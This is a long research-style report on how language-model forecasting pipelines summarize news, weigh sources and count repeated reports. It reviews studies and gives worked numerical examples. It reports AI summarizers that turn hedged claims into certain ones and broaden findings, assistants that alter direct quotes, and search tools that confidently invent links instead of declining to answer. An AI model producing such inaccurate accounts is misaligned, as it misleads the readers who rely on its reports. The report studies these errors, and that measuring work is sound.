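Summarizing can save money when several forecasts use the same summaries, but it can cost more when there is only one forecast. Suppose that fifteen articles average 800 words, or 12,000 words altogether. Expensive models making six forecasts from the full articles would read 72,000 words. If a cheap model reads the articles once and writes a 100-word summary of each, the expensive models read only 9,000 words. But if one model wrote the summaries and then made a single forecast from them, it would read 13,500 words instead of 12,000.

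To get a question-focused summary, a developer gives the summarizer the question and tells it to keep only what seems relevant. Halawi and colleagues tried several prompts for this step and kept the one that led to the best Brier score on a separate set of questions. The alternative is a neutral summary, which the summarizer writes without seeing the question. A system can reuse a neutral summary for other questions, but some of it will cover details that don't matter for this one.

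Like a relevance filter, a question-focused summary can favour signs of trouble, which are often more obviously about the question than signs of calm.

### One article and three summaries

Here is an invented article of 150 words, published in late May:

> Shelling killed two farmers near the border on Tuesday evening, according to local officials, who said it may have been the third ceasefire violation in May. A resident thought the explosion came from an old mine. The defence minister said the government "would not wait forever" for an apology, but an aide later said there was no deadline. Two of the five analysts interviewed for this article thought the truce could collapse by the end of June. The other three expected it to hold, because both armies had kept their heavy weapons behind the agreed line. International monitors have counted three suspected violations in May, down from eleven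 in April. Talks on exchanging prisoners will resume on Thursday as planned. A university database lists 40 similar truces that had lasted as long as this one, eight of which collapsed within the following month.

A neutral summary might be:

> Local officials said shelling had killed two farmers near the border, possibly the third ceasefire violation in May, although a resident suspected an old mine. Monitors have counted fewer suspected violations than in April. Analysts disagree about whether the truce will last. Prisoner talks resume on Thursday.

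A careless summary focused on the question "Will the ceasefire collapse by the end of June?" might be:

> Shelling killed two farmers near the border in the third ceasefire violation in May. The defence minister warned that the government "would not wait forever" for an apology. Some analysts think the truce could collapse by the end of June.

And a summary of that summary might be:

> Analysts expect the ceasefire to collapse after a third deadly violation and an ultimatum from the defence minister.

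The table gives invented likelihood ratios for how a reader might take each version. A dash means that the version omits the evidence.

| Evidence | Article | Neutral summary | Question-focused summary | Summary of that summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at the border | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| The minister's warning | 1.2 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Analysts' opinions | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Fewer suspected violations | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
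| Prisoner talks on schedule | 0.8 | 0.8 | – | – |
| Chance of collapse, if the reader knows the 20% base rate | 13% | 13% | 56% | 82% |
| Chance of collapse, if the reader would otherwise start from 50% | 13% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The neutral summary omits the minister's warning, the split among the analysts and their reason for expecting the truce to hold. The effects of these omissions happen to cancel out. Omitting the base rate matters more, because a reader who doesn't already know it ends up with an estimate of 38% instead of 13%.

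Every sentence in the question-focused summary is based on the article, but the summary omits the words "may have been", the attribution to officials, the resident's doubt and the aide's clarification. It also omits the three analysts who expected the truce to hold and all the other evidence of calm.

The last version contains outright errors. It changes "some analysts think the truce could collapse" to "analysts expect" it to. It calls the warning an ultimatum, although there was no deadline, and "third deadly violation" implies that people died in the first two. Someone who checked this sentence only against the summary it came from might miss the error about the ultimatum, because that summary had already dropped the aide's statement.

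### Framing from the article and framing from the summarizer

The article frames the story by opening with the deaths and leaving the database until the end, and a faithful summary may keep that order. The summarizer adds its own framing when it omits the resident's doubt. A checker who compares the summary with the article will find only the framing the summarizer added.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured one kind of added framing. Four models summarized 1,000 NPR and CNN interviews, and GPT-4o mini classified each interview and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's classification differed from the interview's in 22% to 26% of cases, depending on which model wrote the summary.

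Hardly any summaries changed an interview's sentiment from positive to negative or vice versa. Most changes were between negative and neutral, and all four models summarized negative interviews as neutral more often than neutral ones as negative, so they didn't make the news gloomier overall. But the models were mostly small and are now old. Sentiment is also a crude measure of framing. The careless summary of the ceasefire article might be rated negative, like the article itself, and so pass this test.

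Alessa and colleagues also checked whether summaries favoured the beginning of the source. They divided each interview into thirds and used embeddings to compare each third with the summary. In 4% to 6% of cases, the summary was much closer to the first third than to the middle one. One of their more successful remedies was to summarize each third separately, at equal length. This could help a forecaster find a base rate in an article's last paragraph, but it would also give unimportant paragraphs more space.

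When a summarizer combines several articles, it can also hide how opinion is divided. Suppose the articles quote sixteen experts who expect a truce to hold and four who expect it to collapse. A summary with one sentence for each side makes the experts look evenly split, and one that reports only the majority view makes them look unanimous. A short sentence such as "Four of the twenty experts expected a collapse" avoids both problems.

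### Lost hedges and broader claims

Changing "may have been the third violation" to "the third violation" is a common kind of error. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models reword 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They then used GPT-5.4 mini to judge which version of each sentence, the original or the reworded one, expressed more certainty.

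Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. When the models rewrote the scientific findings as if for the *New York Times*, they changed the certainty of 44% to 75% of them. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. News versions written by people differed in certainty from the original findings 24% of the time, although those writers may have had more information than the single sentence given to the models.

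Judgements of certainty are subjective, and the 129 people who checked a sample often disagreed with one another. GPT-5.4 mini's ratings correlated more strongly with the group's average (0.47) than a typical person's did (0.34).

Larger models weren't reliably better. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of sentences, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-5.4 changed 46%, about the same as the smallest model in its family. It also mostly made the opposite error, lowering certainty in 31% of sentences and raising it in 15%. A developer therefore can't correct for the problem by assuming every summary is overconfident.

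Belem and colleagues also tested longer texts. When models reworked 500 research abstracts, in some cases by summarizing them, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims. There were 3 to 11 times as many increases in certainty as decreases. In 800 radiology reports, the rate of change was only 2% to 5%. The method for matching claims in these longer texts has been checked less against human judgement.

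A summary can also make a claim broader without making it sound more certain. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it dropped a limit on who the result applied to, changed the result from past tense to present, or recommended an action.

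Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. So did 31 of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 by DeepSeek, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 89 by LLaMA 3.3 70B. For full medical articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in a model's summary as in one that experts had written for other doctors.

Some of these changes are minor. Changing "was" to "is" in "surgery was associated with" a lower risk of cancer counts as a generalization, although many readers would hardly notice. Other changes could affect a decision. One abstract reported that two doses of a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people receiving certain treatments. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

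A similar change in a news summary could turn "three officials in the capital expected a deal" into "officials expect a deal". No word in the summary is false, but it suggests that officials in general now expect a deal, when the reporter found only that three in the capital had expected one.

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with this instruction. Belem and colleagues had more success with narrower instructions. When they told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of changed sentences in the news task fell from 64% to 42%. The last instruction also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but many sentences were still wrong.

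The two studies reached different results on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 made changes in certainty more common. They measured different errors, so both results may be right, and developers should test the setting on their own summaries.

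### Repeated summaries and an agent's memory

An agent that works on a question for hours may read more than its context can hold. Many agents therefore condense their earlier reading into notes, and condense those again when the notes get long. The notes can stay in memory after the software has removed the articles, so if they leave out the resident's doubt about the shelling, the agent can recover it only by opening the article again.

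Belem and colleagues tested a simpler version of this process, in which each model paraphrased a sentence and then kept paraphrasing its own output until it had produced five versions. Most of the change in certainty came in the first version for scientific sentences, but it kept growing for radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one version and 40% after five.

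The errors accumulated more slowly than independent errors would have. If each new version had independently raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences still unaffected, the total would have reached 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). But paraphrasing keeps a text at roughly the same length, while an agent's notes have to get shorter, so the loss of whole facts, such as the base rate in the ceasefire article, could be more serious in an agent's memory than these results suggest.

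Question-focused notes can also mislead an agent that reuses them for a different question. Suppose the agent saves the careless summary and a user later asks whether the two sides will exchange prisoners. The article mentioned talks on Thursday, but the notes omit them. If the agent treats the notes as complete, it may conclude that there are no talks. Saving each summary with the question behind it and a link to the article would give the agent a reason to reread the article.

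### Whether summaries change the final judgement

All these experiments compare texts, but to find out how much a summary affects an answer, researchers have to give the same model both the summary and the original. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) did this with 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. One author had labelled ten of them real and 64 fake, meaning false or misleading in a way that could harm viewers. The same model judged each video from its title, its description and one of four versions of its transcript.

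| Version of the transcript | Accuracy | Fake videos judged real (of 64) | Real videos judged fake (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.5% | 1 | 6 |
| Extracted health-related sentences | 82.4% | 9 | 4 |
| Retrieved passages | 77.0% | 14 | 3 |
| Rewritten summary | 54.1% | 32 | 2 |

The drop from 90.5% to 54.1% means less than it seems to, because the set was so unbalanced that calling every video fake would have scored 86.5%. If half the videos had been real and the error rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have been 69% with the full text, 73% with extracted sentences, 74% with retrieved passages and 65% with summaries. The set had only ten real videos, so those differences could easily be due to chance.

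The clearer result is that summaries made the model much more likely to accept a video as real. This resembles the upward shift in Lu and Zhang's forecasts.

The summaries contained fewer tentative words than the transcripts, but also fewer words expressing certainty, so the loss of hedges alone doesn't explain the errors. They also had less emotional and conversational language, while technical terms and the names of institutions stood out more. Wake and colleagues suggest that the summarizer made misleading videos look more coherent and authoritative. If so, a summary in a neutral tone could remove the signs that a source is unreliable.

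The summarizer was a small model, and judging a rambling video is a different task from forecasting with news. The evidence on forecasting is more limited. *From Long News to Accurate Forecast* (2026) tested a system that predicts a series of numbers from past values and news. Its errors grew when the researchers removed the part trained to control how much the system compressed the news. That experiment compared two kinds of compression, so it doesn't show whether full articles would have worked better.

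Halawi and colleagues didn't test their system with full articles instead of summaries, so its gain from retrieval reflects the combined effect of searching, filtering and summarizing. No published study seems to have measured how much summaries alone change forecasts of events.

### How AI assistants reported the news

Studies of complete AI assistants show similar errors in the answers that users see. One of the largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

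Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. All four had similar rates of inaccuracy, from 18% to 22%.

Some errors were small changes of wording. ChatGPT described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience", but its source suggested that he lacked "preparation". Other changes appeared inside direct quotes. A British union leader had complained of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation", but Perplexity quoted her as complaining of "drastic pay reductions" and no "compensation". Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with the quotes.

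Other errors came from mixing up dates. The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that assistants often combined articles from different times into a misleading account. Questions about fast-moving stories, such as the death toll from the earthquake in Myanmar, produced some of the highest error rates. A summary of a news article should therefore always include the publication date.

The figures cover whole assistants, so they don't separate errors made in summarizing from errors made in searching or writing the answer. The assistants were also asked to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which may have made sourcing harder, and the broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies treat their work. Still, the examples are detailed enough that the errors are hard to dismiss as matters of taste.

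Assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study. For the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, although the methods and some product versions had changed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results in July 2026, and the study does not seem to have been repeated with newer assistants.

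A different test from August 2026 had more encouraging results. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, but that the AI summaries shown above search results did worse.

Columbia Journalism Review's older *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested only whether AI tools could identify a source. In early 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts found the original among the first three results, but the AI tools often guessed incorrectly instead of declining to answer. Some invented links or cited copies on other sites. The paid versions confidently gave wrong answers more often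 than the free ones.

### Full text, extracted sentences or a summary

If the articles fit in the model's context window and the budget allows it, giving the model the full text avoids the errors a summarizer can add. The articles' own framing remains, and very long inputs can make a model less accurate. A developer could also give the model the full text of the few most important articles and summaries of the rest.

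Extracting sentences keeps the original wording, so "may have been" can't turn into "was". But it can separate a claim from the sentence that qualifies it. In the ceasefire article, the aide's statement comes directly after the minister's warning and means little without it. Also extracting the sentences before and after each chosen one reduces this risk. Wake and colleagues did this, but their method still missed many relevant sentences.

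If the system summarizes the articles, showing the summarizer the question will probably preserve more useful details, provided the instructions are balanced. They should ask for evidence for and against the event, any figures on similar cases, and any doubts about each claim. A summary written without the question is safer if the system will store it and use it to answer other questions. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches for forecasting, so they should be tested.

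A developer can also have the summarizer put attributions and doubts in separate fields. For the ceasefire article, part of the record might be:

| Claim | Source | Certainty | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelling killed two farmers | Local officials | Stated as fact | A resident suspected an old mine |
| It was the third violation in May | Local officials | "May have been" | None given |
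| The truce could collapse by the end of June | Two of five analysts | "Could" | Three analysts expected it to hold |
| 20% of similar truces collapsed within a month | University database | Count of 40 cases | None given |

An empty field is easier to notice than a missing phrase, and software can reject a record that has no source. The format takes more words than an ordinary summary, and a summarizer may fill a field with something that isn't in the article. Neither Belem and colleagues nor Wake and colleagues tested this format. Requiring an exact quotation in the certainty field would let software check at least those words against the original.

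## Weighing sources and counting repeated reports

When the context shows where each claim came from, a forecasting model can give more weight to some sources than to others. It also has to determine whether five articles that agree are independent evidence or repeat the same report. Mistakes on either point can bias a forecast even if every summary is faithful.

### What a publisher's name should change

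Suppose there is a 10% chance that two governments have secretly agreed to a truce. If they have, a careful newspaper and a rumour site each have a 40% chance of reporting it. If they haven't, the newspaper has a 2% chance of reporting a truce by mistake, and the rumour site has a 20% chance. A report in the newspaper then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.02 = 20 and raises the probability to 69%. The same report on the rumour site has a ratio of 2 and raises it to 18%.

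A model should weight a claim by how often its publisher gets that kind of claim wrong, so the same publisher can deserve different weight on different subjects. A local paper, for example, may cover the town council accurately but the central bank poorly.

### What happens when only the name changes

Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) tested twelve models, most of them small, for such preferences. They gave each model two news stories with the same meaning, each labelled with a different outlet's name, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would pick each outlet about half the time. The larger models instead favoured some outlets consistently, and models with strong preferences ranked the outlets in similar orders. Combining several models' answers may therefore do little to cancel out the preference.

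The researchers also used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents articles from the left, centre and right side by side. Each model had to choose one of three articles about an event. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices largely followed the names. The models chose right-leaning articles much more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

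Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found the same pattern in citations. They gave five models 1,340 questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article on the same event, and counted which articles the answers cited. Their index is left citations minus right citations, divided by the total. It ranged from 5.0% for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6% for Qwen2.5-14B, with GPT-4o at 9.2%. An index of 10.6% means that 55.3% of citations went to the left-leaning articles.

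The index fell substantially when the researchers removed the outlets' names, and swapping the names almost reversed the bias. Without the names, the models had little evidence of an article's political leaning. GPT-4o identified the leaning correctly 64% of the time from the text alone, but 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone.

While these tests measured which article a model picked, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much naming a source changed the probability of an answer. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about a fictional person, place or thing, such as a date of birth. They compared the probability of each answer with and without a named source for each table. The sources were fictional too, so the models couldn't draw on a real outlet's reputation.

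Across 7,440 pairs, the models overall ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured a table with a source over one without, and they tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Schuster and his co-authors note that Wan and colleagues (2024) had examined which features of evidence convince models, including relevance and style, but had not examined the effect of its source.

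Models can also rate the same text differently depending on its stated source. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models evaluate 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. They varied the stated source, for example by attributing a statement to a person or to another language model. From 192,000 assessments, they concluded that the stated source systematically biased the ratings.

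Telling a model to be unbiased doesn't seem to help. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, their preferences barely changed, and some got stronger. Dai and colleagues tried one prompt that asked for unbiased answers and citations, and another that asked the model to analyse each article's political bias first. Both usually increased the lean to the left.

More specific instructions worked better in a shopping test by Khan and colleagues. When they told GPT-4.1 Nano to put price first, it chose the cheapest seller in 70% of cases, up from 48%. An instruction to favour articles that quote a document or name a witness might work similarly, but these studies didn't test one.

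### Justified trust or bias

When two accounts are equally plausible, a model should give more weight to the one from the more reliable publisher. If the publishers' names are swapped, its preference should switch too, so a model that follows the name isn't necessarily biased. Neither study of political news measured how often each outlet had been wrong, so they can't show how much of the preference was justified by the outlets' accuracy.

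A developer could test whether a model weights outlets appropriately by checking a sample of each outlet's past claims against later records. If two outlets are equally accurate on a subject but the model gives them different weights, the difference is bias. Giving two outlets the same weight when one makes twice as many errors disregards useful evidence.

Some of the results from Khan and colleagues look like justified trust. When models recommended research papers, they chose those attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons on health and medicine, but only 19% on computer vision. They adjusted less for the subject when choosing between news outlets, perhaps because most outlets cover many subjects.

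In other results, models' preferences changed when only the description of the source did, so the change can't reflect reliability. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given the service's name, but in 53% when given its X handle. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age than to its founding year.

A name or credential in the text may also be false. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The models accepted a wrong answer more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is" (median gap 17.6 percentage points). Anyone can type "my calculator showed" or a false attribution like the one on Polymarket, so software should take the publisher's name from the link.

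### Why a name sometimes makes no difference

A publisher's name affects search results less than it affects which sources a model cites. Dai and colleagues ran their questions through six retrieval methods and found indices within about 3 percentage points of zero, whether they kept, removed or swapped the names. For BGE, the index was −0.3% with the original names and 0.6% with swapped ones. These methods mostly compare subject matter, and a publisher's name is a weak clue to an article's subject.

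A later step can also remove the effect of the publisher's name. A summarizer may drop the name, or the forecasting model may be too small to have strong preferences. If all the articles point the same way, the model doesn't have to choose between publishers. So finding no effect in one pipeline doesn't show that a larger model would ignore the publisher when reading full articles that disagree.

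Deleting every name would remove much of the political preference, but Dai and colleagues advise against it because the model would lose a way to tell established newspapers from unreliable sites. In the truce example, without the names, the model would have to give the newspaper and the rumour site the same weight.

### Many articles with one origin

News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell their stories, known as wire copy, to other publishers, which often print them with few changes. Five websites can carry the same agency report under their own names, and if the agency made a mistake, all five will repeat it.

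Some shared origins are harder to spot. One anonymous official may speak to three newspapers, or several reporters may rely on the same poll or satellite image. The articles have different authors and wording, but an error in the shared source would affect every article that relies on it. Source dependence is the degree to which reports share an origin and therefore its errors.

Reports are dependent if, when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. Agreement alone doesn't show dependence, because two reporters who separately saw shells land will also agree.

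A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose k reports each estimate some quantity, their errors all have variance v, and any two errors have correlation r. The average of the reports has an error variance of

v[1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

The average of n independent reports has an error variance of v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reports:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Five reports with a correlation of 0.8 count as 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2, independent reports. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent reports can never exceed 1 / r, which is 1.25 when the correlation r is 0.8.

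Suppose an event has a prior probability of 10% and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. In the table, the combined likelihood ratio is 3 raised to the power of the effective number of reports.

| Correlation of errors | Effective number of reports | Probability after five reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% |

The formula assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, as they might for estimates of a crowd's size. A report that an event did or didn't happen is either right or wrong, so the formula gives only a rough answer for most news.

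### When copying is only a possibility

A reader often can't tell whether articles share an origin. Suppose five outlets each report either that a deal exists or that it doesn't. Each has a 0.6 probability of reporting a deal if there is one and a 0.2 probability if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio is again 3. All five report a deal.

If the outlets worked independently, the probability of this agreement is 0.6⁵ = 0.078 if there is a deal and 0.2⁵ = 0.0003 if there isn't. If all five copied one report, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. If the reader thinks copying and independence equally likely, the method used earlier for two possible selection rules gives a likelihood ratio of

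(0.6 + 0.078) / (0.2 + 0.0003) = 3.4.

From a prior of 10%, the probability that the claim is true rises to 27%, close to the 25% that a single report would justify. Unanimous false reports are very unlikely from independent outlets but quite likely from outlets that copied one another. Even with only a 10% chance of copying, the probability would be 42% instead of 96%. Evidence of separate reporting, such as different witnesses in each article, can therefore raise the probability more than several extra articles would.

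### How models respond to repetition

Schuster and colleagues tested whether repetition could overturn the models' preference for government sources. They presented a table from a government agency alongside a conflicting table from social media users, and varied how the second table appeared. The table below shows the average change in the models' source preference compared with when the second table came from a single social media user.

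| Support for the social media version | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 |

Repeating the table made all 13 models favour the social media version, even when the same user was the source both times. When the researchers named both users above a single table, the models still favoured the government. Most of the effect therefore came from the repeated text, not from having a second source. A developer could apply this by showing a wire story once, with a list of the outlets that carried it. This format would suit copies better than separate reports, because a second independent witness should count for more than an extra name in a list.

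Instructing models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers had more success when they trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and prompted it to consider credibility. In the comparison between government sources and no source, this cut the effect of repetition by 79% and kept 73% of the original preference for government sources.

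The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning, and most were released in 2024 or early 2025. Other tests suggest that many models can recognize an exact copy. In arithmetic tests, Kawada and Kellis found that models largely discounted a word-for-word repeat of an earlier message, while a different message with the same answer had more effect. Rewritten copies may be harder to handle.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests a realistic form of this problem, in which one medical trial leads to several papers. For example, one paper reports the results of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, and a later paper analyses the same trial further. A third reports a separate trial, ARISE.

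The researchers gave models the first paper's findings and asked which of the other two came from an independent trial. In a separate conversation, they showed models the first and second STRIVE papers and asked them to assess the evidence overall. GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten attempts, but in all five overall assessments it marked the second STRIVE paper as independent support. It did the same for an asthma drug and a kidney disease drug. Yet in all 45 control assessments, where the researchers added either an exact copy or nothing, it correctly treated the evidence as unchanged.

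GPT-5.5 could therefore recognize a shared origin when asked about it, but didn't account for it when assessing the evidence. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap with logic puzzles. Twelve models adopted 93–100% of the wrong solutions they had rejected when asked only to check them.

In two further medical cases, Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its trial and told the models to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four in five to zero in both cases, and it still counted the independent trials. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B kept making the error every time. The study used few cases and mainly measured whether a model marked a paper as independent, so the size of any resulting overconfidence is unknown.

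Grouping the papers was better than deleting the later one, because a second paper on a trial can contain new results. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link reports of the same study and keep the useful information from each. A follow-up article based on the same leaked document can also add a fact the first one missed.

### How new evidence can displace the base rate

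A model can also go wrong by giving too little weight to what it would have answered without the evidence. Kawada and Kellis measured this in more than ten million trials with twelve models, mostly on mathematical, logical and scientific problems. They express the final odds between two answers as

log(final odds) = w × log(initial odds) + effect of the evidence.

A model that followed Bayes' rule would have w = 1. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested, so the models discounted their initial views whenever they saw a proposed answer.

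Suppose a forecaster with w = 0.4 would give an event a 10% chance without any news, then reads one report with a likelihood ratio of 3. The correct answer is 25%, but the forecaster first shrinks the odds against the event from 9 to about 2.4 (9^0.4), so it answers 55%. If it treats a second such report the same way, it shrinks the updated odds too and answers 77%. The correct answer would be 50% if the reports were independent and 25% if the second was a copy of the first.

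The test results partly support this picture. A second message acted on the odds that the first had produced, and it added less than the first. The weight w was lower when the proposed answer came from a software tool (0.00 to 0.44) than from a user (0.30 to 0.85). Search results usually reach a model through a tool, which could help explain why small models' forecasts of unlikely events rose so much when they read news. But arithmetic is very different from forecasting, and nobody seems to have measured w with news articles.

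The same evidence can also help one model and harm another. Seeing a wrong answer close to the right one raised a model's accuracy on an arithmetic problem from 0.4% to 15.6% when it could almost never solve the problem alone, but cut its accuracy to 41% when it would have solved the problem every time. So a developer can't judge a set of articles without considering what the model would have answered alone.

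### Reports with a known right answer

With real news, it is hard to know the correct forecast or how closely two reports depend on each other. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, avoided both problems by generating their own reports.

In each case, a statement has a prior probability of 25%, 50% or 75% of being true. Two sources each form a view, which is right with probability a. Each source then issues three reports, each of which reverses the source's view with probability e. For example, a source could be a news agency that may have the facts wrong, and the reports could be three versions of its story that may garble what it said.

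A single report is right with probability

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

which the researchers held at 65% in the main test. They varied the dependence, meaning the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another from the same source is right. The table shows how many independent reports are worth as much as three agreeing reports from one source, and what those three reports would do to a prior of 50%.

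| Dependence | Source is right (a) | Report reverses it (e) | Worth in independent reports | Probability after three agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3.000 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.702 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.274 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.000 | 65% |

At a dependence of 0.3, for example, three reports can all say "true" either because the source believed "true" and no report reversed it, or because the source believed "false" and every report reversed it. If the statement is true, the probability of this agreement is 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387. If the statement is false, the two source probabilities swap, giving 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.87. One report has a ratio of 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86, and 1.86 to the power of 1.702 is 2.87, so the three reports provide as much evidence as 1.702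 independent ones.

The formula for normal errors gives 1.875 instead of 1.702 at a dependence of 0.3, and 1.364 instead of 1.274 at 0.6. It is exact at a dependence of 0 or 1 and a little too high in between.

### Why "count each source once" can backfire

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction that, for each source, the model should "use only its earliest original report and count it once." They gave four commercial models 2,976 cases, 744 at each level of dependence, with and without the instruction. The prompts specified the prior, the values of a and e, the dependence, and which reports shared a source.

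The researchers measured error as the squared difference between a model's probability and the exact answer, which is the (f − p)² term in the expected Brier score. The table shows the results when reports from the same source were independent.

| Model | Error without the instruction | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0000 | 0.0441 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0000 | 0.0441 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
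| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0789 | 0.0648 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already had almost exactly the right answer. The instruction made them ignore four useful reports out of six. The increase of 0.044 is more than twice the 0.020 gain from retrieval in the Berkeley forecasting test. The harm shrank as the reports became more dependent on one another, and it disappeared at full dependence, where the extra reports added nothing.

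Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every level of dependence. At full dependence, it counted three agreeing reports as 2.9 independent ones when they should have counted as one, and the instruction cut its error from 0.0312 to 0.0010. When the reports were independent, the instruction caused the model to go from slightly overcounting them to severely undercounting them. The instruction began to help somewhere between a dependence of 0.3 and 0.6.

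GPT-6 Luna had the opposite problem, often repeating the prior and making too little use of the reports. The instruction moved its answers in the right direction, even though they matched the rule's output in only 165 of the 744 independent cases, and in 164 of those the rule's output was just the prior. Opus and Sol matched the rule every time and got worse. A developer who checked only whether a model obeyed the instruction would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about all three.

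The instruction also had different effects on two older open models, which were tested with a slightly different prompt. Qwen2.5-32B's answers improved at every level of dependence, while Gemma-3-27B's got worse with independent reports and better with fully dependent ones.

The choice of which report to keep also matters. If a source's first report disagrees with its next two, the first is more likely to be wrong, but the instruction is to keep it. With independent reports, counting the majority view of each source's three reports once would have had an average error of 0.019, compared with 0.045 for keeping the first. Both rules still give too little weight to a source whose reports all agree, unless the reports are fully dependent.

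A more careful note did almost no harm. It explained that a copy or rewording adds no new information, that different original reports from one source may add some, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. Across the 16 combinations of four commercial models and four levels of dependence, the largest increase in error was 0.0002. But the note also helped less where the blunt instruction to count each source once was most useful. At full dependence, it reduced Haiku's error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the blunt instruction.

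The prompts gave these models information that newspapers don't print. In an exploratory test, the researchers withheld a, e and the exact dependence, and described the dependence only in words. Opus and Sol had both matched the exact answer in all 998 of these cases when the prompt gave the numbers. Without the numbers, Opus matched it in 319 cases and Sol in 435. For real news, where a model may not know which articles share a source, the researchers suggest comparing Brier scores with and without the instruction on questions whose outcomes are known.

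## Measuring how much the sources changed the judgement

Searching, filtering, summarizing and weighing sources can each bias a forecast, and these biases can add up or cancel out. To find the total effect, a developer has to run the whole system on the same questions with different inputs and compare the answers.

### Choosing the questions and keeping records

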